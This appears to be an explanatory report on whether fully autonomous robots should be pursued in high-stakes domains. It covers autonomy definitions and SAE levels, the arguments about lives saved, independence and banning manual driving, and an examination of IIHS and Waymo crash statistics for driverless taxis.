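# Should fully autonomous robots be pursued? The case against full automation in high-stakes work, and the replies

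## What is a fully autonomous robot, and what is in dispute?

A fully autonomous robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts in the physical world with no person approving or watching its actions, usually within set limits. A Tesla running the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software falls outside this definition because someone in the driver's seat watches the road while the car steers, brakes and turns at junctions. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) notes that even those owners remain legally in control. Taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, have no human driver and do meet the definition. Teenagers aged 13 and over may ride in one alone in eight American cities. The company forbids passengers to sit in the driver's seat, according to FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in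 Tampa, other U.S. cities*.

The dispute is about high-stakes domains, where an error can kill, injure or do other irreversible harm. Examples are driving, surgery, care of the frail and war. Some engineers and philosophers hold that robots without human supervisors are the wrong goal in these domains, or a dangerous one. Their reasons concern safety, moral agency, responsibility, public trust and the loss of human skill. Defenders reply that people are often the weaker part of the system and that holding robots back causes deaths. Both sides use "autonomous" loosely, and they disagree partly because they have different machines in mind.

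### Robot, automation, autonomy

A robot has sensors, some means of moving itself or other things, and a program that connects the two. It can have all of these and still have almost no autonomy, as when a soldier steers a bomb-disposal robot by joystick. Automation also includes machines that few people would call robots, such as washing machines. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the car industry's standard for vocabulary, follows the Oxford English Dictionary in defining automation as the use of electronic or mechanical devices to replace human labour. Roboticists first used "autonomy" to mean the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently.

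SAE International nonetheless refuses to call any car autonomous. It objects that people now use the word to mean only "automated", and that the word hides how much a vehicle depends on outside communication. It also objects that autonomy in law means self-government, whereas driving systems run algorithms and obey their users. Its standard discourages "self-driving" for similar reasons. Tesla has since made a similar change in Europe, where the name on its newer cars' screens changed in November 2026 from FSD (Supervised) to Tesla Assisted Driving. SAE's objections are fair, but "autonomous" is now too widely used in debates about weapons, surgery and care to avoid.

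Researchers use the word "autonomous" loosely. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed 500 papers on human-robot interaction for *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*. In 238 of them, "autonomous" was only a label. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of those meant that no human operates the robot while it runs, which Kim and colleagues call operational autonomy. The other definitions included control shared between person and robot, behaviour that nobody specified beforehand, moral reasoning, and freedom to move about or recharge. Inconsistent definitions can make findings conflict. One study found that people trust a robot more as its autonomy rises and another found that they trust it less, probably because one measured how seldom a person intervened and the other measured how clever the robot was.

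### Scales of autonomy

The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank developed the best-known general scale in 1978 while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full list of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation once the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting. It always reports to the person afterwards at level 7, reports only on request at level 8, and determines whether to report at level 9. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

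Writers on weapons usually reduce this to three positions. A person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop watches and can intervene, and a person out of the loop does neither. On the older scale, a person is in the loop at level 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop at the top levels. The shorthand is handy, but it doesn't distinguish a supervisor who has a minute to veto an action from one who has half a second, since both are "on the loop".

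For cars, SAE divides driving into parts and assigns each to a person or to the system. One part is steering, braking and accelerating, and another is watching the road and responding to it. A third is the fallback, or what happens when something breaks or the car reaches the edge of its operating domain. That domain is the set of places, conditions and tasks for which the car's makers designed it to work unsupervised. A successful fallback might end with the car on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on.

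| SAE level | Steers and brakes | Watches the road | Handles the fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when alerted | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a competent driver could go |

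Level 2 is partial automation, in which the machine does the work but a person must watch and be ready to take over. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must respond to an alert. At Level 4, the car must bring itself to a safe stop even if a passenger sleeps through the motorway exit.

A vehicle's SAE level describes the role its manufacturer intends the human to have, not how well the vehicle drives, though people often misread the levels as grades. SAE International warns that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2 and that no set of tests can establish a vehicle's level. The MIT historian David Mindell objects to ranking machines by autonomy at all. The level also does not show whether anyone is supervising the vehicle, since under SAE's rules a prototype with Level 4 software stays at Level 4 while a test driver sits at the wheel. California goes by whether there is a person in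 the seat. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) explains that the state treats Tesla's ride service like a limousine company because every car in the service there has a human safety driver. California's rule is more useful for arguments about supervision, because a robot that someone is watching is supervised, whatever its makers intend for it later.

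### Three meanings of "full"

"Full" autonomy usually means that nobody supervises the robot inside its operating domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met that standard for decades, and Waymo's taxis meet it on ordinary city streets. An operating domain can grow or shrink. Tesla's driverless taxi area in Austin, Texas, grew from roughly 20 square miles in June 2025 to 690 in December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). Waymo's domain shrank in November 2026. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, Kelety (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo then stopped commercial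 freeway rides everywhere it had offered them, but kept running driverless cars on city streets.

A more ambitious meaning is that the robot needs no supervisor anywhere. For cars this is SAE's Level 5, which requires the car to handle any road and weather that a typically skilled driver could manage, so it may still pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that no such vehicle exists. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders on 3 December 2026 that he would be "shocked" if unsupervised driving did not work everywhere on Earth in 2027, with government approval as the only possible constraint. *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026) compares this with his statement in April that customers would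 "probably" have the unsupervised version in the last quarter of 2026. In the first week of December the software in customers' cars still required an attentive driver, and a shareholder from Mexico City told the same meeting that he still had to help his car leave and park.

"Full" autonomy can also mean that a machine sets its own goals, which no taxi does. A Waymo car selects its lane and speed, but the passenger picks the destination, and SAE excludes that choice from the driving task. A robot can also operate without a supervisor and have no goal, like the one Kim and colleagues describe, which wanders around a room at random. Some writers on software set a stricter standard. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. A driverless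 taxi running the code its engineers gave it would not meet that definition.

From here on, "fully autonomous" means working without a supervisor inside an operating domain. It is the only one of these senses that fits machines already working in public. This definition also helps avoid the common mistake of treating a worry about robots that choose their own goals as an objection to a car that goes where its passenger asked.

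Even the modest sense is open to dispute, because companies employ remote workers whom the robot can contact when it is unsure. Waymo (2024) likens this remote assistance to phoning a friend. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops in front of an object that looks too large to drive over, and a remote worker sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to go on. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person steers and brakes in real time, and SAE does not count this as automation. Waymo maintains that its staff never do this, most recently in *Advice, not control* (2026). Futurism reported in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

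The safety engineer Philip Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that the car and assistant should be judged on whether they are safe enough together. He is right that any safety assessment should include the assistants, since a wrong answer from one could hurt someone. But one person assigned to about forty cars cannot watch them all, and if nobody responds, a Level 4 car has to reach safety by itself. If it depended on the remote worker for that, SAE would class it as Level 3. This report therefore counts a Waymo taxi as fully autonomous, though people still help to run it.

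Philosophers mean something largely different by autonomy. For Immanuel Kant, an autonomous will is a free one that follows a moral law it gives itself rather than simply obeying outside commands or its own inclinations. Personal autonomy, in a looser modern sense, means running one's life by values one has reflected on and endorses. A robot vacuum cleaner has full operational autonomy but neither of these kinds. Kim and colleagues observe that if robot autonomy required free will in Kant's sense, current systems could not have it at all. Fully autonomous robots are still possible in the operational sense, but calling a robot autonomous does not imply that it can deserve blame.

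### Where matters stand in late 2026

Driverless taxis are an ordinary business in parts of the United States. Waymo gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 markets, up from about 50,000 a week in May 2024, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026), though some outlets count fewer markets. Tesla runs a smaller driverless service alongside its supervised system, which has about 1.7 million paying customers. Level 3 cars are very rare. Surgery without a surgeon is still experimental. Armed forces already use weapons that work with little human control, such as ship-defence guns that can fire on incoming missiles without approval.

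### Three theses that people run together

"We should not have fully autonomous robots" can mean that nobody should deploy them yet, because they have not proved safe enough. California's freeway ban is a small example, since it lasts until Waymo shows the state that it has fixed what went wrong. Anyone who argues this way has to say what evidence would be enough, and has to drop the objection once that evidence exists. The evidence also has to cover the job and setting in question. The IIHS finding that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers is relevant to taxis in the cities it covered, but it shows little about surgical robots.

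A stronger claim is that nobody should ever deploy fully autonomous robots in a particular domain, usually killing in war. One version is the moral objection that a machine must not decide to end a human life, which making the machine more accurate does not answer. Other versions rest on factual beliefs, for instance that no feasible test could show a robot to be safe in a setting as varied as a home or a battlefield. A better test could refute those versions, but not the moral one.

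Other critics say that engineers and funders should not make full autonomy a research goal, whatever happens to the machines already in service. Kim and colleagues find that researchers generally do regard full autonomy as desirable, and quote one study that calls it "an essential objective". Mitchell and colleagues defend a similar thesis about software agents. Their main premise is that risk to people grows with the control that users hand over, and they conclude that developers should keep to semi-autonomous systems. It is doubtful that the premise applies unchanged to robots. A Level 2 car leaves more control with the driver than a Level 4 car does, yet IIHS points out that supervising a Level 2 car is monotonous, that drivers' attention flags, and that many drivers trust the system too much.

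Someone can hold any one of these views without the others. A passenger may like riding in a driverless taxi and still think that the money behind it would have saved more lives if spent on automatic brakes for ordinary cars. A campaigner against autonomous weapons may welcome driverless ambulances. A bad year of crashes is a reason to delay driverless cars, but not by itself a reason to ban them permanently. Different people would also have to act on each view. A licensing authority can delay a service, a permanent ban requires a legislature or a treaty, and companies, universities and their funders largely choose the research goals.

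They sometimes depend on one another. Anyone who would ban fully autonomous robots from every high-stakes domain has little reason to fund research that would mainly be used there. Some people who want only a narrow ban also oppose the research, because they expect an army or company under pressure to use a capable machine once it exists.

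## Why build robots that need no human supervisor?

A robot can do nearly all of a job while a person supervises it, so the benefits of robots alone don't justify removing the supervisor. Defenders of full autonomy also have to show that having a supervisor causes some loss, whether of lives, time, money or the freedom of the person the robot serves. Some of their main arguments show this much better than others.

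### Lives lost while waiting

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do, even if they still killed some, then each year without them leads to deaths that could have been avoided. To estimate how many, Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, built a simple calculator for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The user enters guesses about how much people will drive, how fast ordinary cars will become safer, how quickly driverless cars will spread, how safe they will be at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade old ones. The model uses these guesses, rather than forecasts of its own, to calculate road deaths for each year with and without driverless cars.

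RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the possible futures:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, against the average driver | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | By release |
| They cover 80% of miles driven | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

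Very little of the gap of 520,000 lives comes from the first few years. Cars 10% safer than human drivers would have prevented about 185 deaths in 2016 if they had covered 5% of the miles driven, while cars 90% safer covering 80% of the miles would have prevented nearly 27,000. Early release saves more lives in the model because it brings the second situation sooner. Buyers take decades to switch, so an earlier start puts more driverless cars on the road in any later year. Kalra and Groves also assume that the software improves mainly through driving on real roads in real weather, so it improves faster when more of the cars are in use.

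In most of the 500 scenarios they ran, early release saved more lives in the short term, and in all of them it saved more in the long term. But they did not recommend release at the first sign of an advantage. Kalra warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and cause more deaths than caution would. Their main report, which Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes at length, concludes that a middle ground may save the most lives. They also knew of no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given threshold. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the work.

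Kalra and Groves assumed that large safety gains would be slow and difficult before widespread release. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and events since then give some reason to doubt that assumption. Waymo has improved its cars in its own taxi fleet, and they had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the IIHS study, according to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*. Some of that learning took place with paying passengers on board, so it doesn't show that a company can perfect a car in private. It does suggest a third option, a small fleet that grows as its record improves, and waiting may do less harm on that path than in the late-release future.

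The total number of lives saved also doesn't show who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that regulators should avoid shifting risk from one group to another, even when total risk falls. Cars that saved many drunk drivers but killed a few more pedestrians would do well in the RAND model, but pedestrians could fairly object to them.

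The larger problem with using the model to argue against supervisors is that it compares driverless cars only with ordinary ones. It includes automatic brakes only as an improvement to ordinary cars. If a watchful driver and a good machine together were safer than either alone, partial automation would save more lives.

The philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, offer a reason to doubt that the pair would be safer. Like IIHS, they expect people who supervise a reliable car to stop paying attention. A distracted driver needs at least two seconds, and perhaps more than thirty, to grasp what is happening on the road. At 110 km/h a car covers about 60 metres in two seconds and more than 900 in thirty. According to its safety report, quoted in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, Waymo abandoned cars that hand control back to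 the driver because people in its internal tests trusted the machine too much to be ready to take over. If we add the premise that supervisors won't be ready to take over, the argument from lives supports removing them. Otherwise it supports whatever mix of person and machine crashes least.

### Taking people out of danger

If a machine can do a deadly job well enough, an employer needs a very good reason to send a person instead. Bomb disposal is the standard example. Arkin and Sukhatme (2015), in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, observe that robots have saved many lives in this work, and that a technician usually steers the robot from a distance. The distance protects the technician, who would be no safer if the robot chose its own movements. The same is true for a damaged reactor or an unstable mine, as long as someone outside can see through the robot's cameras and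 control it.

Danger alone is a reason to use robots controlled from a distance. It becomes a reason to make them autonomous where the control link fails. Arkin and Sukhatme mention underground work, where communication is poor, satellite positioning is unavailable and there is little room to manoeuvre. A robot that stops in a tunnel whenever it loses its signal may be useless or block someone's way out. Arkin and Sukhatme also expect autonomy to shorten each job and let one technician run several machines. Shorter jobs matter when people are waiting near a bomb, though a robot could drive itself to the device and still let a person decide whether to detonate it. Some defenders of autonomous weapons apply the same argument to protecting soldiers, but those robots also endanger other people.

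### Too far away to supervise

Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal, travelling at about 300,000 kilometres a second, takes about 12.5 minutes to get there. An engineer who saw a rock in a rover's path would be looking at a picture 12.5 minutes old, and the command to stop would take another 12.5 minutes to arrive. The delay varies with the planets' positions, and the European Space Agency's *Adventures in time and space* gives a range of four to 25 minutes each way.

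NASA's Perseverance rover drove 246 metres in two and a half hours on 10 December 2025, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). At that speed, it covers about 41 metres in the 25 minutes a radio signal takes on average to travel to Earth and back, so it could hit a rock before engineers could stop it. If the rover instead had to stop after every metre, send a picture and wait for permission to continue, the same drive would take more than 100 hours, even with an unbroken radio link.

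NASA instead divides the driving between its engineers and the Perseverance rover. The engineers normally study the terrain, plot a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send the plan to the rover. The rover builds a height map of the ground ahead from its camera images, compares possible paths and steers around obstacles. It also tracks features from one image to the next to measure how far it has actually moved, because its wheels can slip in sand. NASA JPL reports that with this system, called AutoNav, Perseverance crossed a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in roughly a third of the time earlier rovers would have needed.

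An AI model also picked the waypoints for the drives on 8 and 10 December. Before sending the commands, engineers still ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. People choose the rover's destination and inspect the plan, but nobody can intervene while it drives.

For Mars rovers, the argument does require an unsupervised robot, because live supervision is physically impossible and the alternatives are a very slow robot or none. But this case has little bearing on robots that work among people. A rover that misjudges a slope may end an expensive mission, but there is nobody on Mars for it to injure. It also moves at less than two metres a minute and can usually stop while it plans its next move.

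The closer parallel on Earth is a situation that leaves a remote operator too little time to react. Sparrow and Howard give the example of a child who runs out from behind a parked car. A remote operator would have to notice the child, understand the scene and brake within a fraction of a second, and would start with even less sense of the surroundings than someone in the car. The robot has to handle such moments alone, whatever the rules on supervision. A person could still supervise slower decisions, such as whether to enter a flooded road.

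### Independence for people who cannot do the task

Blind people, children and people with advanced dementia cannot supervise a Level 2 car. The requirement to watch the road therefore excludes the people who would gain most from a car that drives itself. Sparrow and Howard cite an estimate that travel by people without licences, older people and people with disabilities could raise total vehicle miles by up to 14%. Much of this extra travel would be for visits, shopping and medical appointments that people now miss or ask relatives to drive them to.

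For cars, this supports removing the supervisor from the vehicle more directly than the argument about saving lives does, since no improvement in partial automation helps a person who cannot take over. A taxi driver or a remote human driver could also help, so the argument must also assume that human drivers are too scarce or too expensive, or that depending on one is itself a loss. Many people would accept that such dependence is a loss. Carmakers have long sold the ordinary car as a means of personal autonomy, as *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles* points out, and a person who has never been able to drive may want the same privacy and spontaneity.

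Independence can be a reason against full autonomy when the robot works on or near the user's body. Someone who cannot lift a spoon may want a robotic arm that waits for a nod before each mouthful. That person is the robot's supervisor, and taking the role away would reduce their independence. They want to stop needing another person in the room. A good test for whether the user should keep this role is whether they can supervise the task and want to. Many disabled people who would use a feeding arm pass this test, but a sleeping passenger does not.

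### Too few people to do the work

Hospitals and care homes in many places struggle to find staff, and defenders of robots expect machines to fill some of the gaps. Arkin and Sukhatme list a similar advantage of autonomy for armies, that one soldier could do the work of many, which would save money and help governments avoid conscription.

The argument depends on how many robots one person can look after. A taxi with a safety driver needs as many workers as an ordinary taxi, so it doesn't relieve a labor shortage. Waymo has one remote assistant for about forty cars, which would be impossible if each car needed constant attention. A labor shortage is therefore a reason to stop assigning a supervisor to each robot, but not to remove the assistants, mechanics and engineers who serve a whole fleet.

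The argument from worker shortages also assumes that the shortage is fixed. Better pay or shorter training might bring in more workers, and a robot that did the lifting or the paperwork might let existing workers see more patients. Full autonomy has an advantage only in filling whatever shortage remains after such measures.

### Should people be barred from driving?

Sparrow and Howard think that the usual case for driverless cars has a consequence its supporters seldom admit. If the point is to save lives, then a society that has safer machines should stop people from driving. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

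1. People may risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who have not agreed to it.
2. The public tolerates the danger of driving because people need transport, but not danger that transport does not require. Laws against drink-driving reflect this.
3. Once driverless cars endanger other people less than human drivers do, anyone who takes the wheel adds danger that transport does not require.
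4. Driving is then wrong for the same reason as drink-driving, and the law should forbid it.

At that point, they write, human drivers become "the moral equivalent of drunk robots". Until then, they think selling driverless cars is unethical. They expect lawsuits to help change the law. A pedestrian hurt by someone who had switched off a safer autopilot could sue the driver for negligence and the manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel. They do not expect an overnight ban, since people keep their cars for about a decade. They think it more likely that the law will ban manual controls in new cars, or forbid owners to drive by hand a car that can drive itself. But they would like the change to come quickly, because human drivers are hard for driverless cars to predict and may learn to cut in front of cars that always give way.

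Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, give a more careful version of the principle: if two means to an end are equally available and about equally effective, a person must avoid the one that puts others at significantly higher risk, even if the safer one costs modestly more. They argue that this principle best explains why drink-driving is wrong, and that it would apply to all human driving once driverless cars were safer than ordinary cars and just as available, affordable and useful. The legal scholar Michael Dorf, writing for Justia (2016), compares the switch to driverless cars with the adoption of turn signals. Few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, and today nobody defends a right to drive without them.

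Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, reach a similar conclusion by asking why people accept the danger of traffic at all. They use a thought experiment about hand grenades to argue that the risk of each trip is large enough to matter morally, and that people refuse such risks unless they get something in return. On the roads, the obvious benefit is transport. Driverless cars would provide it with less danger, so people on foot or in other cars would gain nothing from the extra risk a human driver imposes. Müller and Gogoll defend a ban on manual driving in regular traffic, and they end by proposing a way to reconcile it with many people's fondness for driving.

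None of this would justify a ban in 2026. Bhargava and Berkey are writing about Level 5 cars, which do not exist. Sparrow and Howard require only Level 4, but the cars must be able to drive in cities and on sealed country roads generally, and no company's operating domain is that wide yet.

### Liberty, fairness and the value of driving

Comparing human drivers to drunk drivers is fair if driverless cars are close to 90% safer than humans, but an exaggeration if they are only about 10% safer. A human driver is ten times as dangerous as a driverless car in the first case and about 1.1 times as dangerous in the second. The 68% reduction that IIHS found corresponds to a factor of about three, though it covers many kinds of crashes, not only harm to third parties.

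A robot can be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than most drivers, because, as Sparrow and Howard acknowledge, young and reckless drivers cause a large share of fatal crashes. Suppose that out of ten drivers, one causes 55 crashes and the other nine cause five each, so the average is ten. A robot that causes nine crashes is 10% better than average, which would be enough for early release in the RAND model, but it is nearly twice as dangerous as nine of the ten people it replaces. Sparrow and Howard answer that governments should aim to reduce total deaths, and that engineers will soon close the gap between the average driver and the best one. The second reply is stronger, because in making it they concede that the careful majority have a reasonable objection until the gap closes.

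Liberals can object on principle. On one common reading of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, the state may forbid only acts that violate other people's rights. Jogging on the pavement instead of a treadmill adds a tiny, unnecessary risk of knocking over a pedestrian, but it violates nobody's rights. Driving may be similar, since Americans drove about 84 million miles for each road death in 2024. Driving to work instead of taking a driverless car adds only the difference between the two risks, whereas going for a drive instead of watching television adds the whole risk of driving. So if driving for pleasure violates nobody's rights, neither does driving to work.

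Bhargava and Berkey accept the comparison but draw the opposite conclusion, that driving on public roads purely for pleasure is often already wrong. They also count an extra risk of even 5 or 10% as significant when it falls on a large population. Ten per cent of the 39,345 American road deaths in 2024 is nearly 4,000 people, and a law affects everyone's trips, unlike a single driver's choice. Their reply is serious, but it implies that much of the driving nearly everyone now accepts is wrong. The Dakota Digital Academy adds that a duty to use driverless cars needs far stronger evidence than permission to use them, because a duty makes every alternative wrong.

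Whether it is fair to expect people to switch to driverless cars depends mostly on what they can afford and where they live. A driverless trip that costs 25% more may be a serious expense for a poor commuter, though trivial for a rich one, and people who already own a working car would have to replace it. Bhargava and Berkey therefore oppose an immediate ban on driving. They suggest tax credits or government buybacks to speed the switch, followed by a ban on selling new conventional cars. Under their principle, a person who can afford only an old car does nothing wrong by driving it. It would be similarly hard to blame a farmer who lives where no company's driverless cars operate.

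Some people also value driving for itself. *Driving Into the Future* mentions the satisfaction of controlling one's own course on an open road, and also mentions people who drive for a living. *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?* (2020) defends only a right to drive on private tracks, after failing to derive a broader right from freedom of movement. Private tracks would preserve some of the pleasure of driving, but they wouldn't help a lorry driver who loses a job or someone who likes being in charge of an ordinary journey.

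The same concern for safety could favour machines with human operators. Streetsblog USA quotes the transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers die at ten times the rate of public transport passengers, and argues for spending on public transport instead. Bhargava and Berkey reply that buses and trains are often slower, more crowded and less flexible, so they don't serve the same end equally well. That is true of many journeys, but a city can change it by running more buses.

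Sparrow and Howard's principle also applies to robots. If a robot endangers bystanders less with a human supervisor than without one, sending it out alone adds an unnecessary risk. On their premises, that would also be wrong unless supervision were very costly or impossible.

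## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers?

Most arguments for driverless cars assume that they crash less often than people do. There is now strong evidence that, on city streets, Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities, and far fewer that injure anyone. There is much less evidence on deaths and freeway driving, and hardly any on other companies' cars.

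### The Insurance Institute's study

The best independent comparison is the IIHS study behind the 68% figure. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, first had to deal with a difference in crash reporting that would make automated cars look much worse than they are in a raw count. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. Until June 2025 the rule covered any physical contact, however slight. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes injury or damage above a threshold, typically $1,000, and they fail to report more than half of all crashes.

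The federal database held 1,692 records for July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because companies filed updates and partly because General Motors filed its own copy of every report from Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned. Without the duplicates there were 977 incidents. The researchers read the written account of each one and dropped 239. Some had happened off public roads or while a person was driving, and others were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Two more accounts were too incomplete to use, which left 736 crashes.

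For each of these crashes, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes if an airbag had gone off, and probably no if someone had complained of pain but then left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They found 80 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported and 79 doubtful ones. They counted the doubtful ones too, which makes the robots look less safe. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these 159 crashes, and 64 of the 89 happened with no human driver in the car.

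For human drivers, the researchers used police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years. They left out freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them. Both counts are of vehicles in crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. The rates are:

- Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 49.96 million miles = 1.28 per million miles
- Human drivers: 901,525 crashes ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles

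Dividing 1.28 by 4.06 gives 0.32, or 68% fewer crashes for Waymo. Human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 203 crashes.

Luck could change the size of Waymo's advantage a little, but it could not plausibly account for all of it. If crashes happen independently of one another, a count of 64 has a standard error of about √64, or 8. Adding and subtracting twice that gives a rough 95% range of 48 to 80 crashes, or 0.96 to 1.60 per million miles, which is 61% to 76% below the human rate. Teoh and colleagues calculated almost the same interval, 60% to 75%.

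The results vary a good deal by city:

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |

The Austin figure of 4% more crashes is almost meaningless, because one crash fewer would have changed it to 48% fewer. The San Francisco figure is more informative, as the same rough method gives a range of 9% to 61% fewer crashes, so Waymo's advantage there is probably real but could be small. However, the human figure for San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city. If crashes are more common in the dense city than around it, the table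 understates Waymo's advantage there.

### How much depends on the researchers' judgement?

Before the researchers applied the reasonable-person test, the sample contained 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or 7.4 per million miles. That is nearly twice the police-reported rate for human drivers. The researchers set aside 308 of these crashes as too minor.

Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had been wrong about 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they judged too minor to count, which is hard to believe. They also checked their decisions against signs of police involvement, which they found in 68% of the crashes they had judged clearly reportable and 16% of those they had judged too minor. Adding back 16% of the 308, and removing none of the crashes already counted, raises Waymo's total to about 113 crashes, which still puts it 44% below the human rate.

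The injury figure is more favourable to Waymo, whose cars had 14 injury crashes, 81% fewer per mile than human drivers. In another seven crashes, nobody recorded whether anyone was hurt or how badly. Counting all seven as injury crashes would reduce the advantage to about 72%. Part of the advantage also arises because the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. That benefits the public but does not reflect how well the car drives, and extra traffic from empty taxis could cancel some of the benefit.

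Separating the crashes by type gives a better picture of how the cars drive. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars from behind, though the statistical range just includes no difference. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than human drivers would have had, but three is far too few to support a conclusion.

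### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a comparison that covers 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, more than five times the distance in the IIHS study, and includes Atlanta as well as that study's four cities. Waymo counts 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than average human drivers would have had, or about 183 crashes instead of 1,024. The gap is widest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It is narrower for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169.

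Waymo's 82% is close to the IIHS figure for injuries, but Waymo counts more of its own crashes, including ones with slight injuries that a human driver might never report, and assumes a much higher injury crash rate for human drivers. Its human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.49. For San Francisco, the benchmarks are 6.71 and 1.27, respectively.

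One reason is that Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes, about 32% of the total, which raises the human rate by roughly half. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. Both corrections are sensible, but together they account for a large part of the result. Without them, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is still about 55% below the IIHS rate for human drivers. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its rate includes minor injuries while the human rate leaves many of them out.

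Airbag deployments are a useful check because airbags go off in a hard enough collision whether or not anyone is on board, and nobody has to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle than human drivers have, without correcting that figure for unreported human crashes. It also cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, that compared its cars with recent models to address the objection that they are simply newer than most. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving those recent models.

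These figures exclude freeways and do not report deaths separately. They also combine many versions of the software, so a good long-term average could hide a bad recent release. A crash counts only if something touched the Waymo. Police databases treat human drivers the same way, so the rule is fair, but it leaves out some of the harm a car can cause by stopping in the wrong place.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes an October 2025 crash that involved a Waymo but no contact with it. A routing error sent the Waymo, which was not approved for freeways, onto US 101 just south of the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. After more than two minutes, an SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which went through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

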